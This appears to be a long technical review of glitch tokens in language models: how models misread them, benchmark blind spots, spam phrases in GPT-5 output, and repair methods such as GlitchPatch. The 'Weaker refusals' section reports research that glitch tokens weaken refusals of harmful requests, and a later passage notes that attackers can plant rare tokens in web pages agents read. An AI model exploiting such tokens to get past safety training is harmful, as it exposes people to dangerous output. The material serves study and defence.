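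Little interpretability research from 2025 and 2026 examines what happens inside a network when it reads a glitch token. Busigin and Pinter mention under-trained tokens as a reason to study word assembly, but their experiments use ordinary words. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* reviews GlitchHunter, GlitchProber and GlitchMiner, and of these only GlitchProber examines activity inside the layers.

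### Why one wrong answer rather than another

A model that cannot interpret a token still generates text. It may infer the string from the rest of the prompt, continue as if the token were missing, or treat the token as another one with a similar vector. Each of these behaviours would produce a different pattern of errors.

If the model relies on context, its answer should change when the prompt changes. The cases where GPT-4 returned words from the question fit this prediction. DeepSeek's errors on " Nameeee" may be similar. The prompt that Willison records gave almost no clue to the string's meaning, because it only told the model to repeat the string and output nothing else. The model answered with emoji or a mathematical expression, which are at least plausible things for someone to want copied exactly. Neither answer preserves the word "Name", so they don't show the partial reading seen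 with "fortawesome".

If the model ignores the token, its answer should be about the same when the token is deleted. GPT-3's "I can't hear you" would be a reasonable response to a request with empty quotation marks. In an informal test with GPT-2, a forum user inserted a long "ÃÂ" token into the phrase "Paris is the capital of", and the model still wrote about a capital city. GPT-2 may have learned to ignore such tokens, as *Glitch token catalog* proposes. Weight decay could also have the same effect without any such learning, by shrinking the token's input vector almost to zero. Comparing the model's next-token probabilities with and without the token would test whether the model ignores it, but could not distinguish between these two causes.

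If the model substitutes a similar token, the same wrong word should come back under different prompts. Several OpenAI models consistently gave "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp", which fits this explanation best. Replacing one glitch token with another also fits, especially if their vectors are nearly identical. But GPT-3's vectors are private, so Rumbelow and Watkins could not check whether the vector for "distribute" was close to that of " SolidGoldMagikarp". The same check is possible for " Nameeee" in DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, though the model's varied readings of that token already count against a single fixed substitute.

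Substitution doesn't easily explain why GPT-3 kept producing the same few word pieces. Besides " newcom", Rumbelow and Watkins often saw "slaught", "senal" and " volunte". The model gave "slaught" for both "SpaceEngineers" and " Skydragon", and either "slaught" or "senal" for "GoldMagikarp". Neither GPT-2 nor GPT-J showed the " newcom" pattern.

Training adjusts output embeddings to lower a wrong token's logit, but only in the directions that final states take during training. One possible explanation is that a glitch token produces a final state in a direction that training seldom covered, where the logits of rare word pieces were never pushed down. Those pieces could then have the highest logits for many different glitch tokens. A researcher could test this hypothesis in an open model by comparing the final states that glitch tokens and ordinary tokens produce.

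If rounding causes the changing answers at temperature 0, as Rumbelow and Watkins guessed, the final state does not clearly favour any token. In a common 16-bit number format, values between 16 and 32 are 1/64 apart, and a gap that small between two logits corresponds to a difference in probability of less than 2%. Once the first token changes, the rest of the answer can change too. A strong match with one neighbouring token would make one output clearly the most probable and keep the answer stable. The explanation may therefore differ from token to token, with substitution more likely for " SolidGoldMagikarp" than for " guiActiveUn", whose answers varied.

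### " petertodd"

The token " petertodd" attracted attention because GPT-3 seemed to associate it with an elaborate character. *Glitch Tokens*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, lists three by Watkins with "petertodd" in their titles. He reported that in poems and stories, GPT-3 tended to describe " petertodd" as a villain or a dark force, and " Leilan", another glitch token, as a kindly goddess.

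The simplest explanation is that both tokens occurred in training and kept some of their original associations. Peter Todd is a Bitcoin developer, and Leilan is a character in Puzzle & Dragons, a game full of gods and dragons. When the forum user inserted "ertodd", the fragment inside " petertodd", into the sentence about Paris, GPT-2 wrote about cryptocurrency in two of three samples, so the fragment's vector can't be entirely untrained. It is also unsurprising that a model would associate " Leilan" with a goddess if the token mostly appeared in lists of game characters.

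The darker themes around " petertodd" need a further explanation, since Bitcoin doesn't obviously suggest a villain. They could have come from arguments and accusations in online discussions of cryptocurrency. They could also have come from the form of the request, because a poem or story about an unknown figure needs a role for that figure, and a villain is a common choice. GPT-3 may then have built on the first ominous word it produced. Near-equal logits would make that first word partly a matter of chance, but a theme that recurred across many separate runs would require some lasting bias in the token's vector or in the prompts.

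A researcher could distinguish these explanations by giving the model the same prompts with invented names, ordinary usernames and other glitch tokens, then having people rate the results without knowing which name produced them. If the model turned invented names into villains as often as it did " petertodd", the prompts would explain the pattern. If it did this only with " petertodd", the token's vector would have to carry a negative association, which could have come from ordinary training text.

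## What the failures mean for reliability in use

Most software rejects input it can't handle. A language model rejects nothing in its vocabulary, because looking up a row in the embedding table works equally well whether or not training ever improved that row. The network then turns whatever it finds there into fluent text. Glitch tokens therefore support an argument about what test scores can show:

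1. A model accepts every entry in its vocabulary.
2. Accepting an entry does not show that the model can use it.
3. Rare entries have almost no effect on average benchmark scores.
4. So a good score puts no useful limit on how badly the model behaves on rare entries.

Language models accept any text as input, with minor exceptions such as control markers that some services remove from users' text. The single example of " SolidGoldMagikarp" is enough to show that a model can accept text it can't handle competently.

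The claim about benchmarks rests on arithmetic. Suppose a share q of a benchmark's questions contain a glitch token, and the model's accuracy is b on those questions and a on the others. The glitch tokens then lower the score by

q(a − b)

If glitch tokens affect 0.1% of a benchmark's questions and reduce accuracy on those questions from 85% to 35%, the overall score falls by 0.05 percentage points. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 0.36 points, seven times as large. In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, repairing more than 80% of the glitch tokens in each of three models also had little effect, raising the average score on four benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming by at most 0.025 points.

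A score also describes only questions like those in the test. If a model answered 10,000 random questions without an error, we could be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of similar questions. If a token never occurs in the test, the model could get the same score whether it handles that token perfectly or always fails on it.

The argument applies to average scores. Developers can avoid the problem by prompting a model about every entry in its finite vocabulary, which makes glitch tokens easier to find than most rare failures. But they can't test every combination of tokens. Llama 3's 128,256 tokens form more than 16 billion ordered pairs, and a token that a model repeats correctly on its own may still cause an error in a longer text.

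### How often a user would meet one

Under-trained tokens may be too rare to matter. They hardly ever appeared in the training text, so prompts that resemble that text will rarely contain them.

How strong this objection is depends on how much text the model reads. If under-trained tokens make up a share f of all tokens and are scattered at random, a document of n tokens contains at least one with probability

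P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−fn)

The frequencies in this table are assumptions, chosen to show the range.

| Share of under-trained tokens | Article of 1,000 tokens | Report of 20,000 tokens | Coding session of 250,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 2.0% | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 18% | 92% |

A short chat is fairly safe, but an agent that reads a large body of code may encounter an anomalous token even if these tokens are rare.

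Glitch tokens are much more common under a broad definition than a strict one. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4's glitch tokens made up 2.62% of the tokens in public chats, or about 26 in every 1,000. Most of these must do little harm in ordinary sentences, because GPT-4 would have been unusable if each one had spoiled an answer. Tokens that meet a strict definition are more likely to cause an error, so it would be misleading to combine the exposure from one definition with the failure rate from the other.

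The assumption that the tokens are scattered at random is also unrealistic. If a string occurs 50 times in each document that contains it, only about a fiftieth as many documents are affected as random scattering would predict. Most users are therefore less likely to encounter the problem, but the affected documents tend to belong to the same people.

Program code is a good example. FHIR, one of the under-trained strings that *From Where Words Come* traced to a single project, is the name of a widely used standard for exchanging health records. A team that writes hospital software might use it in almost every file. The string "fortawesome" is part of the package names of a popular icon library, so it appears throughout the code of websites that use the library.

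The tokens can also be concentrated in one language. In Zhang and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-4o failed to repeat almost half of the polluted Chinese tokens, most of which are spam phrases. Few people would type these phrases in a normal conversation, but anyone using the model to remove spam from a Chinese forum would constantly give it them as input.

Agents read logs, web pages and files that neither the user nor the developer wrote. An attacker can deliberately put rare tokens on a web page, so a token's frequency in ordinary text is a poor guide to how often hostile pages will contain it.

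The consequences of a failure depend on how the output is used. If an agent miscopies the name of a function, the program will usually fail to run, and the agent can correct the mistake. When a summary describes the wrong product or a spam filter misreads an advertisement, no similar failure reveals the mistake.

### Practical tasks in unrepaired models

In their October 2026 preprint, Tang and colleagues measured how glitch tokens affect practical work. They sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and tested the unrepaired models on three tasks. The models answered 43.7% of questions about named things correctly, copied 39.5% of strings exactly, and completed 52.6% of code identifiers. Mean accuracy was 45.2%, and the models failed at least one task on 70.7% of the tokens.

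These tokens met the preprint's broad three-task definition, so the sample includes many that are probably not under-trained. The sample also excluded normal tokens and gave rare glitch tokens the same weight as common ones, so the 70.7% is not the share of users' requests that fail.

The failures appear to be concentrated in particular tokens. If failures on the three tasks were independent, about 9% of the tokens would have passed all three (0.437 × 0.395 × 0.526), but 29.3% did. Tokens that failed at least one task failed about 2.3 of the three on average. The tokens that passed may include many that had failed only the character-counting test.

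Some of the errors would probably occur however the tokenizer split the text, because obscure products are hard to describe. But when Tang and colleagues fed the models the same strings as other tokens, mean accuracy rose to 67.8%, so at least 22.6 points of the loss came from the original tokenization. The damage also seems to be mostly confined to the glitch tokens themselves, because the same change altered accuracy on questions about neighbouring normal tokens by at most 0.2 points.

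### Weaker refusals

Glitch tokens can also make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request. Tang and colleagues report in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (USENIX Security, August 2026) that this effect carries over between model families and tokenizers and also affects commercial models and moderation systems. They disclosed their findings to nine leading providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

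The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. The conference paper reports an average unsafe rate of 96.36% before repair. The October preprint, by an overlapping team, reports 23.4% for 1,000 harmful requests per model. In the preprint, another language model judged the answers and agreed with human judges 93% of the time. These rates are too far apart for either to serve as a general estimate of how often glitch tokens defeat a model's safety training.

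An unsafe rate also includes requests that a model would have answered without a glitch token. In the preprint, the rate fell from 23.4% to 6.1% after repair, which suggests that most of the unsafe answers depended on how the text was encoded.

Under-training less easily explains the transfer between tokenizers. A string that is one poorly trained token in one vocabulary is usually several ordinary tokens with well-trained vectors in another. If the same string weakens refusals in models with different tokenizers, part of the effect probably comes from the strangeness of the text itself, which safety training may not have covered. Comparing glitch tokens with equally strange strings made of well-trained tokens would show how large that part is.

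### Gambling phrases in GPT-5 output

In 2026, users of OpenAI's GPT-5-series models reported that the models wrote strange phrases that were not in the prompt. Many were Chinese advertisements for lotteries and pornography, much like the spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary.

The first reports came from people using Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Ryan_Rosztoczy1 started the main thread on the company's developer forum, *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, after finding lottery phrases in both messages and code. Both times, Codex seemed to be using its file-editing tool. *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT* (Pinheiro, 2026) dates this report to 27 January.

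Another user in the thread posted a log from 20 February in which GPT-5.3-Codex finishes a reply in Japanese and then continues with a row of plus and hash signs, a tool call written out as text, an Armenian word and a Chinese lottery phrase. Reports about OpenAI's API followed. In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a developer says GPT-5.2 wrote Chinese and Thai advertisements instead of calling a tool, then repeated the tool's name until the developer restarted the server. Users reported the same problem with GPT-5.4 in a live product, and one said it was affecting clients (*5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*). In *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text*, Chinese phrases came after the normal output of scheduled tasks.

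The Chinese technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿) gives a fuller chronology in *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article on why ChatGPT puts these advertisements in chat titles. By April the phrases were so familiar that when someone on a Chinese developer forum complained about getting lottery advertisements through a reseller of GPT access, others congratulated him on getting the genuine model.

OpenAI's support account at first asked for examples, results from other models and the IDs of affected requests. It acknowledged the problem on 24 July according to Pinheiro, or 25 July according to 爱范儿, a difference that time zones could explain. In the reply 爱范儿 quotes, OpenAI said it knew of the issue and expected a future model update to resolve it.

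In mid-August the phrases began to appear in the titles that ChatGPT gives to conversations. 爱范儿 reports that they became less common in September and had almost disappeared from the answers. But on 16 October Pinheiro still received a notification with the characters "彩在线", which resemble the name of an online lottery, above a conversation in Portuguese. These are all users' reports, and they don't show how often the fault occurs.

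### Why a model would write a token it hardly knows

Training lowers the logit of an unused token at every step, so a token that never occurred in training should be among the least likely for a model to write. The gambling phrases seem to contradict this.

The tokens for these spam phrases may have appeared in training. Several of them have long vectors in gpt-oss, which suggests that the phrases occurred in its training text. If the same is true of the GPT-5 models, the phrases would be unlikely in most contexts but not all. The forum posts also show text rather than token numbers, so the models may have written some phrases as several common tokens.

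Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's models read these phrases badly. When the developer in *Is ChatGPT hacked?* asked ChatGPT to translate the output, it treated the Chinese as gibberish, while Google's Gemini translated it easily. ChatGPT also missed a Thai phrase that followed an opening bracket until the developer removed the bracket. Similarly, GPT-4 could read " davidjl" only without the leading space. The bracket and the Thai phrase may likewise form a single, poorly trained token.

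Chance alone doesn't explain the outputs well. If a phrase had a probability of 10⁻⁸ at every position, a model would write it about once in 100 million tokens, anywhere in its answers. The reported cases instead cluster around tool calls and the ends of messages. One such phrase may make others more likely to follow, as Zhang and colleagues saw with polluted tokens, but that doesn't explain the first one.

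Users and reporters have proposed several causes.

| Proposed cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A hacked account or hidden advertising | The phrases are real advertisements | Unrelated users saw them, in one case with a clean system prompt and no web search |
| Faulty text encoding in developers' own code | The phrases appear next to structured data | They are readable phrases, and they also appear in ChatGPT's own titles |
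| Very long conversations | A Codex user saw Chinese only when the context was long | That user's log shows about 38,000 tokens of input in a window of 258,400 |
| Spam in the data used for fine-tuning | It would raise the phrases' logits directly | It doesn't explain why they cluster around tool calls and endings |
| Failure to end a message properly | Many phrases follow a complete title or sentence | It doesn't explain why the extra text is so often spam |

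爱范儿 combines the last of these with the presence of unlearned tokens in the vocabulary. The article suggests that a small reasoning model writes the titles and sometimes fails to produce the control marker that should end them. One title included what looked like the model's private reasoning, with a reminder in English to use one to four Chinese words. Another ended in the same plus and hash signs as the February log. 爱范儿 argues that when the model fails to stop, it picks from the tokens it never learned, most of which are spam.

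The evidence that the model fails to stop is fairly good, but the idea that it then picks an unlearned token at random is less convincing. The 773 tokens that Zhang and colleagues labelled polluted are only about 0.4% of the o200k vocabulary, so a random choice from the whole vocabulary would rarely produce one. Some of the extra words are also related to the title. For example, the model added the Kannada word for "picture" after a title about creating a comic.

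爱范儿 also says that models with cleaner vocabularies have never had this problem. That may be true of gambling phrases, but stray foreign text is more widespread. LukeConnell (2026), in *AI Studio Real-time Actions contain Asian language characters*, reported Asian-language characters at the end of English text in a Google product. A clean vocabulary might therefore change what a model writes after an error without preventing the error.

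The model seems to have been following the right format for tool calls but writing substitutes for some of its parts. In the message format that OpenAI published for gpt-oss, a tool call includes a channel name, "commentary", then the name of the tool, a control marker and the word "json". In the forum logs, a gambling phrase often appears between the tool's name and "json", where the marker would normally go. The Armenian word in the February log means "comment", and an earlier log contains a Telugu word with the same meaning followed by the English letters "ary".

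An unlikely token could become likely if the software that runs the model blocks a control marker, because the probabilities of all the other tokens then rise so that they still add up to 1. When a marker with a probability of 0.999 is blocked, every other probability is multiplied by 1,000, so a token at 0.0003 rises to 0.3. The developer who saw the fault in GPT-5.2 had set the maximum number of tool calls to zero and turned off parallel calls, and could not reproduce the fault after removing both settings. One of the GPT-5.4 users also had parallel calls turned off. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether these settings block any markers, and chat titles don't normally involve tool calls.

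Blocking doesn't change the order of the remaining tokens, so the phrases would already have to rank just below the marker. They might if the marker was unused during pretraining. Its output vector would then have acquired the direction that unused tokens share, and later tuning would have trained the network to produce final states that match this vector. Those states would also raise the logits of other poorly trained tokens. A researcher could test this conjecture in gpt-oss by blocking the marker in ordinary tool calls and recording which tokens rank next.

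Fine-tuning could also have taught the models the habit. OpenAI's *where the goblins came from* traces frequent mentions of goblins by the company's models to a reward signal used in training. Similarly, if a tool call containing a stray phrase still ran during training and earned a reward, that could make the phrase more likely to appear in the same place in later calls. OpenAI has confirmed a cause for the goblin mentions, but none of the explanations proposed for the gambling phrases has been confirmed.

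## Repairs and prevention, and what they show about the cause

Repairing a failure can also help show what caused it. If engineers change one part of a model and the failure disappears, either the fault was in that part or that part can compensate for a fault elsewhere. GlitchProber, which adjusts activity in the middle and late layers, could not distinguish these two cases. Three repair methods from 2026 work differently. GlitchCleaner adds trained weights to the late layers, GlitchEdit changes the token's own vector, and GlitchPatch leaves the model unchanged but splits the same string into different tokens.

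### New weights in the late layers

Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, describe a small add-on that works only when the prompt contains a known glitch token. They build it in four steps:

1. They exclude control markers, undecodable tokens and unreachable tokens.
2. They ask the model to repeat every remaining token at temperature 0 and list the failures.
3. They attach small trainable branches to the feed-forward blocks near the output.
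4. They train only these branches, on prompts containing the listed tokens paired with the right answers.

The branches use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + λ(α/r)AB

Here r is the width of the thin matrices and α is a scaling constant. Both are set to 4. The gate λ is 1 if the prompt contains a listed token and 0 otherwise. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the branches modify the two matrices that produce Z₁ and Z₂ in each of layers 19 to 28. Each matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 11,008, so its branch has 4 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 60,416 parameters. The twenty branches add about 1.2 million parameters, or 0.02% of the model's total.

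Fan and colleagues report repairing an average of 86.88% of glitch tokens in five chat models, from 69.38% in Gemma-2b-it to 94.80% in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. But they trained and tested the branches on the same tokens with the same prompt wording, so the branches could have memorised the answers. Specifying one of 32,000 tokens takes 15 bits, so the answers for Llama 2's 4,743 glitch tokens come to about 71,000 bits, which 1.2 million parameters could easily store. With suitable training data, the method also repaired 92.45% of failures on the length task, which depends heavily on general skill, so it seems able to correct wrong answers whatever their cause.

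The result shows that some trace of most glitch tokens reaches the late layers, because otherwise the branches could not learn a different answer for each one. In an untied model, even a random, untrained vector could leave such a trace by serving as an arbitrary label. Training the branches on half the glitch tokens and testing them on the other half would be more informative. If the network already encoded the strings but failed to copy them, the repair should carry over to the unseen half. A repair that relied on memorised labels would not.

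Fan and colleagues call the repair lossless because the gate leaves the model unchanged on prompts without glitch tokens. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Gemma-2b-it's score fell from 10.99% to 9.33%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rose from 75.58% to 77.33%. If the gate works as described, these changes come entirely from questions that contain a listed token. The repair also slowed Llama 2 from 66.3 to 62.8 tokens per second.

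### Editing the vector itself

Tang and colleagues introduced GlitchEdit in the same conference paper as GlitchQuiz. It needs no training and changes only embeddings. In the version that Tang and colleagues used as a baseline for GlitchPatch, the procedure mixes a glitch token's vector e with those of its normal neighbours. If n is the average of the neighbours' vectors, a simple form of the mixture is

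e_new = (1 − α)e + αn

GlitchEdit tries 1 to 10 neighbours and values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which allows up to 100 different edits per token. It then checks the model's behaviour and keeps the original vector if no edit passes.

In the ten-model comparison, GlitchEdit repaired 58.39% of glitch tokens. In an untied model, editing a token's input vector changes nothing else in the network, so a successful edit is more direct evidence of a bad vector than a successful repair by GlitchCleaner's retraining. However, trying many edits gives borderline tokens many chances to pass.

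The neighbours are other tokens, so their vectors cannot identify the missing string. If weight decay has left the token's own vector very short, an equal mixture consists almost entirely of the neighbours' vectors. GlitchEdit therefore probably works best on vectors that still carry much information about their tokens.

The safety results fit this account. Tang and colleagues report that GlitchEdit reduced the average unsafe rate from 96.36% to 2.87%. In the GlitchPatch preprint's milder test, the unsafe rate was 8.8% after GlitchEdit and 15.6% after GlitchCleaner, although GlitchCleaner repaired more tokens. A model may be able to refuse a harmful request without identifying the strange string, as long as the string's vector no longer disrupts how the model processes the rest of the prompt. But GlitchEdit also targets unsafe behaviour directly, which could explain its advantage over GlitchCleaner.

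### Deleting merge rules

The obvious way to avoid a bad token vector is to stop the tokenizer from producing that token. In a preliminary study for GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues deleted the final merge rule of every glitch token, so the tokenizer split each of these strings into at least two pieces. They then repeated the three-task quiz on the whole vocabulary.

This fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 40.73% of those in Qwen3.8-27B. It also broke 9.73% of the normal tokens in Llama and 6.48% in Qwen. In Llama, it repaired about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300. Because normal tokens are far more numerous, the share of glitch tokens rose from 17.17% to 18.91% in Llama and from 11.86% to 12.74% in Qwen.

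Deleting glitch tokens broke normal tokens because the tokenizer builds some longer tokens from glitch tokens, such as "rastructure" in Qwen's vocabulary. Without "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model fails the quiz on a word it previously handled correctly.

Undoing more merges did not consistently help. At two levels, the share of repaired tokens fell to 33.14% in Llama but rose to 44.23% in Qwen. At three levels, it was 37.84% in Llama and 38.61% in Qwen. The damage to normal tokens grew with each level.

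### Finding a replacement for each token

GlitchPatch keeps all the merge rules and replaces a glitch token only after the tokenizer has finished. "Infrastructure" therefore remains one token, while "rastructure" on its own becomes several. The replacements come from a table that GlitchPatch builds in advance.

To find candidate replacements, GlitchPatch treats the positions between a string's bytes as points and links two points if a normal token covers exactly the bytes between them. Each path from the start of the string to its end is a candidate. In the toy vocabulary built from "hug", "pug" and similar words, "hug" can be replaced by h·ug or h·u·g. Ordinary BPE would never produce h·u·g because it always merges "u" and "g", but GlitchPatch can use such sequences because they decode to the same text.

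The search then works as follows:

1. It estimates how often the model fails on each piece and each neighbouring pair of pieces, and uses these estimates to pick the eight most promising sequences.
2. It discards any sequence that fails one of three check questions, which cover repetition, spelling and length.
3. It scores the remaining sequences on twelve further questions, four for each task.
4. It tests the best sequence on four new questions and saves it only if the model answers all of them correctly.

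A replacement can add at most eight tokens. With the default settings, its score is

U = fixed/12 − 2 × broken/passed before − 0.02 × tokens added/8

"Fixed" counts questions that the model got wrong with the original token and gets right with the replacement, and "broken" counts the reverse. Suppose a model passes 5 of the 12 questions with the original token. A three-token sequence adds two tokens, fixes 6 questions and breaks 1:

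U = 6/12 − 2 × 1/5 − 0.02 × 2/8 = 0.095

A four-token sequence adds three tokens, fixes only 4 questions and breaks none:

U = 4/12 − 0 − 0.02 × 3/8 = 0.326

Both exceed the minimum of 0.05, and GlitchPatch chooses the four-token sequence. Breaking one question costs as much here as fixing 4.8 questions gains.

### Results on ten models

Tang and colleagues compared four repair methods on ten models. The counts of broken normal tokens are totals across the ten models, and the other figures are averages.

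| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Preparation | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.63% | 382 | 2.19 hours | about 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.39% | 182 | 4.28 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | Late feed-forward weights | 70.73% | 713 | 10.41 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | Input tokens | 85.10% | 0 | 0.89 hours | under 0.1% |

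GlitchPatch repaired the most tokens in every model, with repair rates from 80.50% in Gemma-4-E4B to 91.04% in Llama-3.1-70B. The average share of bad tokens fell from 14.88% to 2.27% of the vocabulary.

No normal tokens were broken because the table lists only glitch tokens. A prompt with none of them reaches the model unchanged, so the answer at temperature 0 is unchanged too. This guarantee does not cover prompts that mix glitch tokens with ordinary text. On four general benchmarks, the table changed the input of 489 questions across the ten models, which corrected five wrong answers and made two right answers wrong.

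In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 glitch tokens (5.00% of the total) have no possible replacement. Most are single bytes or other short units that can't be built from smaller tokens, as would be the case for "h" in the toy vocabulary. For the other glitch tokens, the repair rate rises with the number of possible replacement sequences, from 85.4% for tokens with one to three sequences to 98.7% for those with more than fifty. This is partly because there are more sequences to try.

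The comparison calls for caution. Five of the six people who wrote the GlitchPatch preprint also wrote the conference paper that introduced GlitchQuiz and GlitchEdit, so largely the same team designed the new method, the test and one of the competitors. GlitchPatch also selects its replacements by their performance on the same three kinds of task that the final quiz uses, although the questions are worded differently.

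It is also unclear why GlitchCleaner broke 713 normal tokens. In Fan and colleagues' published design, the gate stays closed unless the prompt contains a listed glitch token, so the model should answer a quiz question about a normal token as it did before the repair. The version in the comparison may therefore differ from the original. An independent comparison would be valuable, especially as the GlitchPatch code was not yet public when the preprint appeared.

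GlitchPatch also can't help when the model writes a bad token that was not in its input, as with the gambling phrases in GPT-5 output. Because the best replacement depends on the model's weights, developers have to rebuild the table after every round of fine-tuning. On eight A100 graphics processors, this took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours per model.

### Does the fault lie in one vector?

GlitchPatch splits a token into several without changing the text or the model's weights. If a model misunderstands "fortawesome" as one token but understands it as several, the string's obscurity cannot be the whole cause, and the later layers must be able to process it. The simplest explanation is that the single token has a poor input vector. But splitting a token has other effects, which could account for some of the repairs.

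Splitting a token may help only because it makes the letters easier to spell and count. To address this, Tang and colleagues score repetition alone, and GlitchPatch still repairs 82.2% of the tokens that fail it (81.8% in Llama-3.1-8B). Subtracting the published totals suggests rates of roughly 87% for tokens that fail spelling but not repetition and 90% for those that fail only the length task, assuming that each token's repair counts the same way under all the definitions. Exposing the letters seems to help a little, but most of the effect remains when only repetition is scored.

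Tests on ordinary text provide a partial control. In *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), splitting prompts into single characters raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy at counting a letter in common words from 66.5% to 73.5%. But it lowered the model's score on CUTE, a benchmark that tests models on the make-up of their tokens, from 68.0% to 52.7%. When asked to repeat ordinary words split in unusual ways, the model succeeded 92.0% of the time.

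Normal tokens by definition pass the repetition task when intact, so a 92% success rate after splitting is no evidence that splitting makes ordinary words easier to repeat. Splitting does make most glitch tokens easier to repeat, so the benefit seems specific to them. However, the two studies used different prompts, and a proper control would split glitch tokens and matched normal tokens in the same test.

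The choice of split also matters a great deal, as the repair rates for three models show.

| How the glitch token is split | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last merge undone | 38.4% | 41.9% | 43.5% |
| Last two levels undone | 35.1% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| Single characters or bytes, no length limit | 47.6% | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| Search limited to pieces from the token's own merges | 72.4% | 73.8% | 76.5% |
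| Full search | 85.0% | 87.5% | 89.0% |

A single fixed split repairs only about half of the tokens at best. Some simple splits fail because they leave a piece that is itself a glitch token. Others probably fail because the network cannot assemble the pieces, as with Llama 2 and "advance·d". This second kind of failure suggests that a bad vector is not the only problem, because if it were, almost any split into well-trained tokens should work.

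The full search gets much of its advantage from repeated attempts. With only its most promising sequence, GlitchPatch repaired 71.83% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 87.50% when eight sequences were available. A token that only just fails the scoring questions might pass after almost any small change to the prompt. Under the original tokenization, only about 0.1% of Qwen's glitch tokens failed all twelve questions, which suggests that the model can still partly read many of them, although some questions are easy to guess, such as whether a length falls in a given range. A useful control would be to keep each token intact, try eight harmless rewordings of the prompt, and count how many tokens pass.

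Splitting the input can also help the model write its answer. If the prompt contains a string in pieces, the model can copy the pieces without using the glitch token's output vector. Repeating the string correctly could therefore bypass a fault in writing the token as well as a fault in reading it. Questions about meaning avoid this problem. When the models described entities whose names contained glitch tokens, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 69.3% after the repair, which is good evidence that many of the original failures were in reading.

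The repair can also be tested on the text that follows the glitch token, where the model doesn't have to copy or spell the token's string. Tang and colleagues measured the loss on the next 32 tokens in natural passages. Those tokens were the same before and after the repair, and their total loss fell by an average of 3.8%. If the loss averaged 2 nats per token before the repair, that drop would make the 32 tokens together about 11 times as probable. Splitting a well-trained token should not normally improve predictions of the text after it, but confirming this would require the same measurement on normal tokens.

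Together, the tests support the claim that a poor input vector causes many of these failures. They do not show that 85.10% of glitch tokens have a poor vector, because the search, the letters and the output side may each contribute. The quiz's broad definition also includes many tokens that are probably not under-trained. Running GlitchPatch on the 556 Llama 3 tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed with their strict test would show more directly what happens when under-training is the likely cause.

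### How well models read unusual splits

Developers normally train a model on only one way of splitting each text, so it is surprising that retokenization works at all. Zheng and colleagues tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks after splitting the prompts at random into smaller tokens. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its original performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. When the prompts were split into single characters, the models kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively.

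This tolerance depends partly on instruction tuning. Base models wrote garbled text such as "haviin" when the prompt was split into single characters, although the base version of Llama-3.1-8B repeated 90.8% of oddly split words correctly. Neither the base nor the tuned version could reliably distinguish an oddly split word from a misspelled one. Zheng and colleagues concluded that both kinds of model understand the text but treat it as misspelled, and that base models then imitate the spelling mistakes. GlitchPatch's results on chat models may therefore not carry over to base models.

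The tolerance also varies by language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested models in 27 languages on six tasks. Random splitting reduced average performance by 23.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4% in Qwen3-8B and 9.9% in Gemma-3-12B, relative to each model's normal score. Most of the loss remained when the random splits had about as many tokens as the original, so the position of the boundaries matters as well as the number of tokens.

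Both studies split whole prompts, while GlitchPatch replaces single tokens, so its side effects should be much smaller. But Ghosh and Jyothi found that sensitivity was greatest in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Retokenization may therefore work less well for glitch tokens in those languages, so a failed repair there would be weaker evidence that the token's vector was fine.

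### Preventing bad tokens

The most direct way to prevent under-trained tokens is to build the vocabulary from the same filtered text that the model will train on. GPT-NeoX, whose developers did this, has far fewer confirmed under-trained tokens than OLMo v1.7, which borrowed its vocabulary. The main drawback is that developers have to settle their training text before they build the tokenizer. They also give up the convenience of reusing an existing one. If they later remove a source or change the mixture of languages, the vocabulary will no longer match the training text.

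Developers can also count how often each token occurs in the tokenized training text. They have to tokenize the text anyway, so counting adds almost no work, and it finds rare tokens of every origin, including those from a single repetitive file. If they count before training starts, they can still change the vocabulary and tokenize the text again.

Matching the tokenizer's training text to the model's does not prevent fragment tokens, because ordinary BPE creates them from any text. *Scaffold-BPE* (2024) changes the algorithm. While building the vocabulary, it marks the fragments as "scaffold tokens" and keeps them out of the model's final vocabulary, but the tokenizer still uses them temporarily when it encodes text. The fragment "rastructure" could then help build "Infrastructure" without reaching the model as a token, which avoids the damage that deleting merge rules caused.

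Removing fragments makes the tokenizer more complicated, and text that contains a removed fragment on its own takes more tokens. *BPE Gets Picky* also removes fragments during training, when their IoS score reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, the toy token "ug", which scored 0.75, would stay.

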